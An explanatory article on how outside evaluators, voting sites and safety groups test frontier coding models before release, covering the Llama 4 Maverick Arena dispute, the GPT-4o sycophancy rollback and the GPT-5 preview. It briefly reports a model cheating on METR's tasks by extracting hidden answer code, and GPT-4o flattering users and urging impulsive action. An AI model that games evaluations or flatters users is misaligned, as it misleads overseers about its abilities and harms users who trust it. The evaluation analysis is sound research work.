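# How outside evaluators test frontier coding models before release, and how their findings shape launches

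## Who tests a coding model before its release, and what they are given

A coding model is an AI system that writes and changes software on request. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable ones, called frontier models. Before releasing a new model, a company tests it with its own staff and also gives it to outside evaluators, usually for some days or weeks and under a promise of secrecy. These evaluators include start-ups that sell coding tools, reviewers, websites where the public votes on anonymous outputs, and government institutes that look for national security risks. Some judge whether the model writes good code, and others judge whether it is safe to release.

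### Basic terms

Testers often receive a different version of the model from the one the public gets. Developers save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently. For example, one may fix a bug by changing three lines, while a later one rewrites the whole file.

Most coding models now work as *coding agents*, which carry out tasks in steps. Asked to repair a broken login page, an agent opens the relevant files, runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. It works through a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and context and carries out its actions. When the agent decides to run the tests, for example, the harness starts them and returns any error messages to the model. A better harness can improve a model's results considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third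 party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because customers are likely to use it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, such as several hundred bug reports from public software projects, with a point for every repair that passes the project's tests. Fixed scoring still leaves room for judgement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that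 contained the expected answer. The same runs gave an estimate of about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement.

Other methods don't use a fixed task set. In a *vibe check*, someone uses a model on real work and reports their impressions. For example, a programmer might spend an afternoon building a small app with it and note where it got stuck. In a *blind vote*, a user picks the better of two outputs without knowing which models made them. An *A/B test* gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. The maker of a code editor might switch half its users to the new model and count how many of its suggestions each group keeps. After the launch, the model's developer reports its tests and the risks it found in a *system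 card*, which for a coding model might include how often the model deleted files without permission.

### The kinds of outside evaluator

Contracts differ, but the usual arrangements are roughly as follows. "Safeguards" here means the filters, monitors and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

| Evaluator | What it receives | What the developer wants to know | What it returns | Payment |
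|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that build coding products | A pre-release model, with safeguards seldom mentioned in public accounts | Does the model do better on real workloads, and where does it break? | Benchmark scores, bug reports, impressions | No fee on record; the benefit is a product ready on launch day |
| Reviewers and independent developers | A pre-release model, sometimes several candidates in turn | What do you think of it? | Private comments, then a published review | No fee on record; income from readers and from their own products |
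| Public voting sites | One or several versions under anonymous labels | Which output do users prefer? | A rating from blind votes, and users' conversations | Some sell evaluation services to developers |
| Benchmark makers | Private access by arrangement | How does the model score against its rivals? | Scores and cost figures | Some sell private testing |
| Safety evaluators | One or more checkpoints, often with and without safeguards | Can the model do dangerous things, or deceive its overseers? | A risk finding, often with a summary in the system card | Varies; some refuse payment |
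| Governments | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Does the model have abilities that bear on national security? | Findings for the developer and for other agencies | Public money |

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a few customers tried Claude Opus 4.6 days before the public could. Reviewers do similar work for an audience. Every, a publication that also makes software, has several staff members test each new model on jobs such as shipping code and editing articles, and calls its reviews Vibe Checks.

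Voting sites rely on large numbers of strangers to judge models. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, where OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, an unreleased model receives at least 1,000 votes under an anonymous label, unless its developer withdraws it sooner. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model from the site.

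Safety evaluators need a different kind of access, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and an attacker who got around the refusals could use that ability. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore lets evaluators in cybersecurity and biology test models both with and without safeguards, and lets several groups read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a second version that it calls "railfree", and the raw reasoning. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

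Even so, most of this testing is done without seeing inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests to the model and read its responses, sometimes with the reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the chance to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator everything. External evaluators often get only black-box access. No number of requests covers everything a user might type, so they can miss a dangerous ability because they never tried a request that would reveal it. Companies have a reason to limit access, because deeper access makes the model easier to steal or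 reconstruct.

Some outside experts review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and modify, its staff trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, and changed it on their advice. OpenAI has also recruited through an open call, *Early access for safety testing*, which invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to use its next models.

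Evaluators differ in whether they take money from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its safety assessors, whatever they find, but some decline. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts model access and free usage from the companies. LMArena sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, and has committed to treating all models alike. Artificial Analysis, which runs widely used benchmarks, offers developers "private benchmarking and launch support", but its independence policy, in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, bars them from paying for results or for a place on its site. The largest sum on record is from Anthropic, which would pay the consultancy Accenture at least $1 billion over five years and take in its evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will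 let outside groups test its models during training*. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic wrote that such money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

### From candidate checkpoint to launch day

Companies' and testers' accounts, put together, give a rough order of events, though in practice the stages overlap.

The developer first narrows its checkpoints down to one or more candidates, mostly by internal testing. Outsiders have had little part in this stage, but that began to change in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models during training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), its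 safeguards and the systems that monitor it, but not the quality of its code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Next, candidates go out to customers, reviewers, voting sites and safety evaluators. Outside findings can have the most effect at this stage. A developer with several variants on a voting site can use their ratings to choose among them; LMArena describes codenamed models as a way for companies to "learn about what to release publicly". If time allows, complaints can also lead to further training, and Arena passes users' conversations to the developer for that purpose. Testers may notice the model changing while they use it. Lee (2026) writes in *Sometimes You Have to Delete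 Everything* that "deadlines shifted, release candidates changed" while Every was trying out Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Lee does not say whether the testers' reports caused any of this.

Once the developer settles on a checkpoint, more training would produce a different model and cast doubt on the tests already done, so the developer has to respond to late findings by changing what surrounds the model. It can rewrite the system instructions, the standing text that a model receives before any user's request, for example to tell a coding agent to run the tests before it declares a job finished. It can also tighten the safeguards, open the model to a limited group first, or postpone the launch. Safety findings in particular require time between the choice of checkpoint and the launch. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published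 principles for its assessors in September 2026, which include time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them.

Evaluators who test a model early can still influence it, but they may be describing a version that never ships. If they wait for the final checkpoint, they test the right model, but by then its developer can change little about it. Longer testing does not solve this problem because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the version the evaluators received no longer resembles the one on sale.

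On launch day, the developer publishes the system card, customers enable the new model in their products, and reviews come out within hours. Scores take slightly longer, with Artificial Analysis aiming to test leading models within 24 hours of release. Arena marks ratings it gathered before launch as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

### What the public cannot see

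Confidentiality agreements cover much of this testing. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with safety assessors, who need written approval before they publish. The confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and "versions and snapshots" of a model that the public never received. An evaluator who tested an early checkpoint is therefore not free to describe how it differed from the released model, even after the launch. Outsiders would need that comparison to judge whether testing changed anything. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts academic publications based on the publicly available version.

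OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and made no changes to its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also has its own secrecy rules (METR, 2026). It gives each unreleased model an animal codename and tells only the researchers involved who the developer is. It also warns staff against even confirming that they lack access to a model, because if they deny having access to one model, their silence about another suggests that they have it.

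Much of testers' influence comes through private conversations. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, said in Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* that the labs ask "What do you think?" before Every publishes anything, because they want to improve the model and would rather hear bad news early. The public learns of these conversations only if one side discloses them. If a developer withdraws a model from Arena and never releases it, the model gets no place on the leaderboard, and the public learns of it, if at all, from users who noticed an unfamiliar codename. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader assessment of AI companies, in which METR offered participants a "silent exit". METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the participants had shaped the assessment's design.

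Most accounts of testing before release therefore come from people with an interest in the launch. Anthropic says customers' candid assessments "directly shape" the version it ships, yet its account of the Opus 4.6 tests describes no change that a tester brought about. The customers it quotes sell or run products built on its models. Every depends on the companies it reviews, and Shipper admits that conversations with them occasionally get heated. Every still published a harsh review of Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and such criticism deserves more weight than praise because the reviewer has something to lose by publishing it. A company can easily say that feedback mattered, so the claim is weak evidence unless someone can name the fault a tester reported and the change that followed.

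## Anonymous models on public voting sites, and the dispute of April 2025

Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, ran the site and let anyone compare chatbots on it. The early leaderboard in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. By May 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena, and developers were quoting its ratings in their launch announcements.

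In each blind vote, two randomly chosen models answer the same request. Arena discards the vote if a model reveals its identity in the conversation. Because every model is anonymous during voting, a developer can include an unreleased one without voters noticing.

### How an unreleased model gets its rating

The site has had written rules for this since March 2024. In the 31 May 2024 version, LMSYS (2024) described much the same procedure as the 2026 rules, including the anonymous label, the private rating and the model's removal. Along with the rating, the developer received a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

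The public leaderboard listed only models that outsiders could use. If a developer released a model during its anonymous test, Arena switched to the procedure for public models and published a rating at the end. A developer that disliked a private rating could therefore keep it private by not releasing that version.

Many developers run their models on their own servers, and Arena sends users' requests there. These developers therefore see every prompt their model receives, in addition to the rating and the sample, but the requests don't show them which answer won.

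The rating itself works like a chess rating. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should then win about 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the votes. With a lead of 20 points, A should win about 53%, a difference few users would notice in ordinary use. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating of 1400 has no meaning without other models to compare it with.

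Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. In December 2023 it moved to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make those votes most probable. The method can compare two models that were never matched against each other by using their results against the same other models.

Every rating carries some chance error, because a different group of voters would have chosen slightly differently. For models of similar strength, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. It is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. Dozens of models can have ratings within a range not much wider than these errors, so a small error can move a model several places in the ranking.

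### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick went straight to second place on Arena. Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, credited the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Readers who missed those words would have assumed that the downloadable model had earned it.

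On 8 April Arena published a statement, quoted in part by Willison (2025), saying that the version on its site, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and added the downloadable Maverick to the site. By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

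The fall of thirty places exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder pointed out that many neighbouring models were only slightly apart, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. The battles themselves are more informative than the ranking. A reviewer who read them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* found that voters consistently preferred Maverick's long-winded answers, many of which were wrong. This is one reader's impression, but anyone could check it against the published battles.

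It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that nothing specifically forbade customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the label. But the 2024 policy reserved the leaderboard for models the public could use. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the dispute, told the Financial Times on leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

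### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks later, at the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues, from the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, published a much broader criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that private testing gave a few large developers an advantage that the leaderboard concealed. Cohere had its own models on Arena, and the paper acknowledges that the study grew out of frustration with how rarely one of them appeared in battles.

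The public data did not include private tests, although under the 2024 policy votes on unlisted models were to be released with the label "anonymous". The researchers therefore collected their own sample. Between January and March 2025, a script entered 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked both models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie to avoid affecting the ratings.

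The researchers linked most of the unlisted models to a company through the models' answers about their origin. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's total was 43 with the separate image leaderboard included. They could not identify another 14 models. The answers are imperfect evidence because they are sometimes wrong, but dozens of consistent answers under the same label are hard to explain unless they are correct. All 27 of Meta's variants appeared in the run-up to Llama 4, so its count for those three months may not be typical.

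Testing many variants gives a developer an advantage because it can release the one with the highest rating. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points, as it would after about 1,200 votes. Luck pushes some ratings up and others down. On average, the highest of the ten ratings is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so that copy looks about 15 points better than it is. A developer that tests only one copy gets no such advantage on average.

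Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with up to 50 variants. Their headline result was that testing ten could raise the best score by about 100 points, but later in the paper they give a much smaller figure, about 50 points from twenty variants. Neither gain comes from luck alone, because the simulated variants also differed in true strength, as real candidates do when a company trains them on different data or with different settings.

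The paper's appendix gives a formula for the combined effect:

expected gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

Here N is the number of variants, σ_noise is the standard error of a rating, and σ_true is the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. After 3,000 votes, σ_noise is about 6 points. If σ_true is 20 points, twenty variants give a gain of about 51 points, which fits the smaller figure. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a σ_true of about 46 points. But the formula overstates the gain when N is small, and with the exact value of 1.54 for ten variants, σ_true would have to be about 65 points.

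It is hard to know whether candidates for a real launch differ that much, but the researchers' live experiments offer a little evidence. In March 2025 they submitted two variants of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The standard deviation of those two scores is about 27, including measurement error, so a spread of 20 is plausible and one of 65 looks high, though one pair of variants from one company can't settle the question.

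They also submitted two copies of the same model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. With a 17-point gap, the higher-rated model would be expected to win about 52% of votes between the two, and each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The experiment confirmed that chance can separate identical models by several places.

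The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. One reason was that Arena selected some models for battles far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, whereas Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%.

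Such data could help a developer prepare for future votes, because users repeat some prompts. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with another model as the judge. The version without Arena data beat a reference model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time, a relative improvement of 112%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Training on Arena data seems to have taught the model to please Arena's users without making it more capable in general.

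### Arena's reply

Arena answered the paper claim by claim, and several of its corrections were sound. It objected that the 112% gain came from ArenaHard, which has no human voters, not from Arena itself. The abstract the researchers later presented at the NeurIPS conference names ArenaHard. Arena was also right that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error, so their scores were no evidence that its ratings were unreliable beyond the usual noise.

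The sides disagreed about open models partly because they counted different models as open. The paper had put open-source models at 8.8%, and Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download under a restrictive licence, but the researchers had put those in a separate category. In later slides, Singh and colleagues put the share of data going to proprietary developers at 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for everyone else, close to Arena's figure.

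The argument over the 100 points was more substantial. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the result came from the spread between variants that the researchers had chosen. Arena simulated identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The researchers' formula gives about 18 for the same case, so the two sides' estimates of the effect of luck were fairly close. Arena added that this effect fades after launch as new votes come in.

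The remaining gain comes from real differences between variants. Arena saw nothing wrong with it because, in its view, a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. The arithmetic partly supports this. With a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant, about nine tenths of the winner's expected lead is real, meaning new voters would also prefer that variant. But voters may not prefer what a buyer needs. The experimental Maverick really was more popular than the version Meta released, so more votes would not have changed the result.

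Arena defended its policy as fair, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, within the site's capacity. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But four of those nine tests were part of the researchers' own experiment, which weakens the comparison. Although the policy was open to everyone, it still favoured developers who knew about it. Cohere had not tested privately before, and the sample contained no private models from academic laboratories.

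Arena also denied having an "unstated policy". Anonymous testing was not secret, as Willison (2024) had quoted the rule a year before the dispute. But the 2024 text did not mention that a developer could test many variants at once. Arena promised in its reply to state this explicitly, which suggests that the researchers' criticism had some merit. Arena did not dispute that the number of battles was unequal, and explained that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable to use.

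Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. In an objection that went unanswered, Willison (2025) replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this was the problem, because a company could test dozens of variants, release the highest scorer and leave no trace of the others. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and their scores.

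### The rules since the dispute

LMArena issued a new policy on 27 May 2025, which now stated that every developer could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score would count as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list the models it had retired and to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but not the private votes.

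By April 2026 Arena had extended the provisional label, now called "preliminary", to every model with votes from an anonymous test, however many variants its developer had tried. This is a good safeguard against a variant being chosen because of lucky votes, since the fresh votes come from people who had no part in choosing it. At least one of the two models in every battle must now be public, and at least a fifth of battles must involve only public models. Arena still gives developers their rating and users' conversations privately, but its written policy no longer includes the 20% limit on what it shares.

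A developer can now also put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release. To do so, it must announce the early access publicly, release the model within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, a condition that a repeat of the Maverick affair would break. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one.

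The researchers had also asked Arena to limit the number of private variants and to publish the scores of all of them, including those a developer withdraws. The 2026 policy does neither, so someone who sees a new coding model at the top of the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants its developer tested.

### Voting on websites and apps

Chat ratings are a poor guide to how well a model builds software, because users mostly read the answers without running any code. Arena first tried to improve on them with WebDev Arena, where two models built a web application from the same request and users voted on the results. Code Arena succeeded it in November 2025.

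In Code Arena, the models work as coding agents. A user might ask for "a markdown editor with dark mode". According to Arena, each model plans the job, then creates and edits files through tools while the user watches the app take shape. The user can ask for changes, look at the source code and try both finished apps before choosing one. Arena records every file the models create or edit so that others can retrace how an app was built. It started a new leaderboard for Code Arena because votes from WebDev Arena came from a different system and would not have been comparable.

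Arena asks voters whether the app does what it should, is clear and responsive, and matches the request. Voters also judge design and taste. These are sensible criteria for a website, and automatic tests are bad at measuring most of them. For example, a program can check that a button saves a form, but it can't easily measure whether users would find the button.

However, voters can judge only what they notice. Suppose two models each build a household budgeting app. One app has smooth animations and attractive charts but loses its entries when the user reloads the page, while the other looks plain but keeps them. A voter who clicks around for a minute will probably choose the first, and would regret it within a day of real use. Security holes and untidy code are even easier to miss. Voters can read the source code, but few will go through several hundred lines to cast one vote, and none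 will have to maintain the app afterwards.

Presentation already affects votes in chat, where Willison noted that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. Websites offer many more ways to make a good first impression. Arena checks whether changes to its own interface shift people's votes and corrects for them, but this can't correct for voters' preference for attractive pages. If a developer uses the votes to choose among ten candidates, it will tend to pick the one with the most appealing style, even if another writes sounder code. Companies that sell coding products run their own design tests with people who know what the page is for.

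A high rating in Code Arena is therefore good evidence that people like a model's websites at first sight. It is weaker evidence that the sites work, and little evidence of how well the model handles tasks with no visual output, such as repairing a database or speeding up a server.

### Unnamed models on OpenRouter

Developers can also try out unnamed models on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to models from many companies and switch between them easily. OpenRouter publishes how much text each model processes, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), but doesn't collect votes.

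One such model, Quasar Alpha, appeared in the spring of 2025. It was new to the monthly ranking that Willison reproduced on 30 April and was already sixth, with 296 billion tokens. Its entry, unlike those around it, did not begin with a company's name, such as Anthropic or Google.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested at the time that OpenRouter's rankings might become a good alternative to Arena's. OpenRouter's customers use models for real work, often have their own private tests, and lose money if they choose badly. This makes the rankings useful for judging coding models, since a programmer who keeps sending work to one has presumably seen whether its code runs. But usage also depends on price, and Willison pointed out that a single large customer could shift the ranking by changing models. A company that offers an unnamed model on OpenRouter can learn how it handles real requests,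 but the token count alone doesn't show whether customers were satisfied.

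## Testers' impressions and two OpenAI launches in 2025

Testers mostly give a developer impressions, and before a launch the developer has to decide how much those impressions should count if they conflict with numbers such as votes and usage counts. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some testers had doubts but the numbers looked good, and OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within a week. In August, outside developers who tried GPT-5 early praised it, but much of the public was disappointed.

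The April testers were OpenAI's own staff rather than outside evaluators, and GPT-4o was a general chatbot. The case is still useful for understanding coding launches because developers seldom publish, as OpenAI did here, how they weighed testers' impressions against numbers in a release decision.

### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Staff train a base model on examples of good answers. They then have it answer many requests, score the answers with several measures called reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One signal may reward correct answers and another answers that users like. Staff test many small changes separately,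 then combine the promising ones into a single candidate.

OpenAI next runs the candidate on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff who design the model's behaviour also do vibe checks to judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful. Safety tests mainly cover direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result can stop a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results mostly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they use ChatGPT.

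The April candidate changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of honesty). People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so training on these ratings can make a model more agreeable. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

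OpenAI's review did not catch the model's sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because users had responded well, and a week later it called that decision wrong.

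The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on the test because of its flattery.

The New York Times later published a less favourable account, which The Decoder summarised. It reported that a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly warned that HH was too sycophantic to release, but management approved it to improve engagement. In both accounts, staff had doubts and favourable user data outweighed them, but the accounts conflict on whether anyone identified the sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's managers overruled a specific and correct warning, which is harder to excuse than overruling vague unease.

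OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system instructions as a quick, partial fix. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed only in a longer post on 2 May.

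In that post OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions were poor, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let interested users try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

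Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that he saw no specific commitment from OpenAI not to repeat the mistake. This is slightly unfair, given what OpenAI said about blocking launches. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise. Mowshowitz's own rule, which is easier to apply, is that if a vibe check goes badly, the company must at least find out why before it decides to launch.

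The old process also treated personality as separate from safety. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on an academic statistics blog, called this naive because there was already evidence that language models can persuade users of things that aren't true.

### How much one tester's doubt should count

A short calculation shows why the good A/B result should not have settled the matter. It uses invented figures, since OpenAI has not published real ones. Suppose that 10% of candidate models have a serious defect, and that an experienced tester flags 60% of the defective models and 15% of the sound ones. Among 2,000 candidates, 200 would be defective, and the tester would flag 120 of these. The tester would also flag 270 of the 1,800 sound models. So 120 of the 390 flagged models would be defective, or about 31%:

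P(defect | flag) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

One flag triples the risk, although the model is still more likely to be sound than defective.

Then the A/B test comes out well. How informative this result is depends on how often defective models do well in the test compared with sound ones. The table shows how the 390 flagged models would fare in three possible tests, again with invented figures.

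| Test that the flagged model passes | Defective models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a serious defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test that 90% of both kinds pass | 108 of 120 | 243 of 270 | 31% |
| A/B test that 90% of defective and 70% of sound models pass | 108 of 120 | 189 of 270 | 36% |
| Sycophancy test that 20% of defective and 90% of sound models pass | 24 of 120 | 243 of 270 | 9% |

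If users like models with and without the defect equally often, the good result leaves the risk at 31%. If the defect is flattery and users enjoy it, a good result means the defect is slightly more likely. Only a test for the defect itself could have cleared the model, and OpenAI had no such test in April.

If a delay would reveal any defect, a 31% risk justifies it whenever a defective launch would do more than about 3.25 times as much harm as the delay. Waiting would probably have done OpenAI little harm, because it considered the update subtle and had not announced it.

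The 15% is the least reliable figure in the example. Some testers dislike any change of tone, and if they flagged half of all sound models, one flag would raise the risk only from 10% to about 12%. A developer can estimate this rate only by recording its testers' objections and checking later which were justified. With the original figures, flags from two independent testers would raise the risk to 64%, but agreement between testers who have already discussed the model with each other is weaker evidence.

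### The GPT-5 preview

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A couple of weeks earlier, as Willison described after the launch, it had invited him and four other developers to a "preview event" at its headquarters. The others were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx. Willison had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a video release, and at that point only suspected that the event might concern GPT-5. The developers, who were paid for their time, spent a couple of hours trying the new models while a camera crew filmed them for a launch video. The preview was separate from METR's safety tests of GPT-5.

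The payment was unusual for an early reviewer, and Willison disclosed both it and the filming on launch day. He says he accepts no compensation for writing about specific topics, and OpenAI paid for his time, not for a review. After a Microsoft event that September, Willison (2025) also disclosed that the company had covered his flight, hotel and some dinners but had not paid him for his time.

Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, written by Wang, describes what some of the developers tried on camera. Browne had the model program a ball bouncing inside a hexagon, a popular spot check. Hylak tested the model's writing. Wang gave it an old codebase that he had failed to fix over several months, despite dozens of hours with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 added code to log what the program was doing, asked Wang to report the logs back, and found the solution.

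The developers also built personal websites. Hylak's imitated Mac OS 9, an Apple operating system from 1999, and included a working paint program. He reported in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On* that GPT-5 produced most of the site in one attempt, and that a photo app and a browser took about another half hour. He knew the site worked, but he had never looked at the code, so he could not say whether another programmer could maintain it.

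A harder test came from Hylak's own company, Raindrop, which monitors AI products and wanted to add two software libraries with conflicting requirements. OpenAI's earlier model o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both failed to resolve the conflict. Opus 4 guessed at a cause, edited some files and ended with a list of things to try. GPT-5 repeatedly ran a command that shows why a project needs a given package, took notes between runs, and then changed the right lines in several folders. This is better evidence than the website, because the problem was real and two other models had already failed to solve it.

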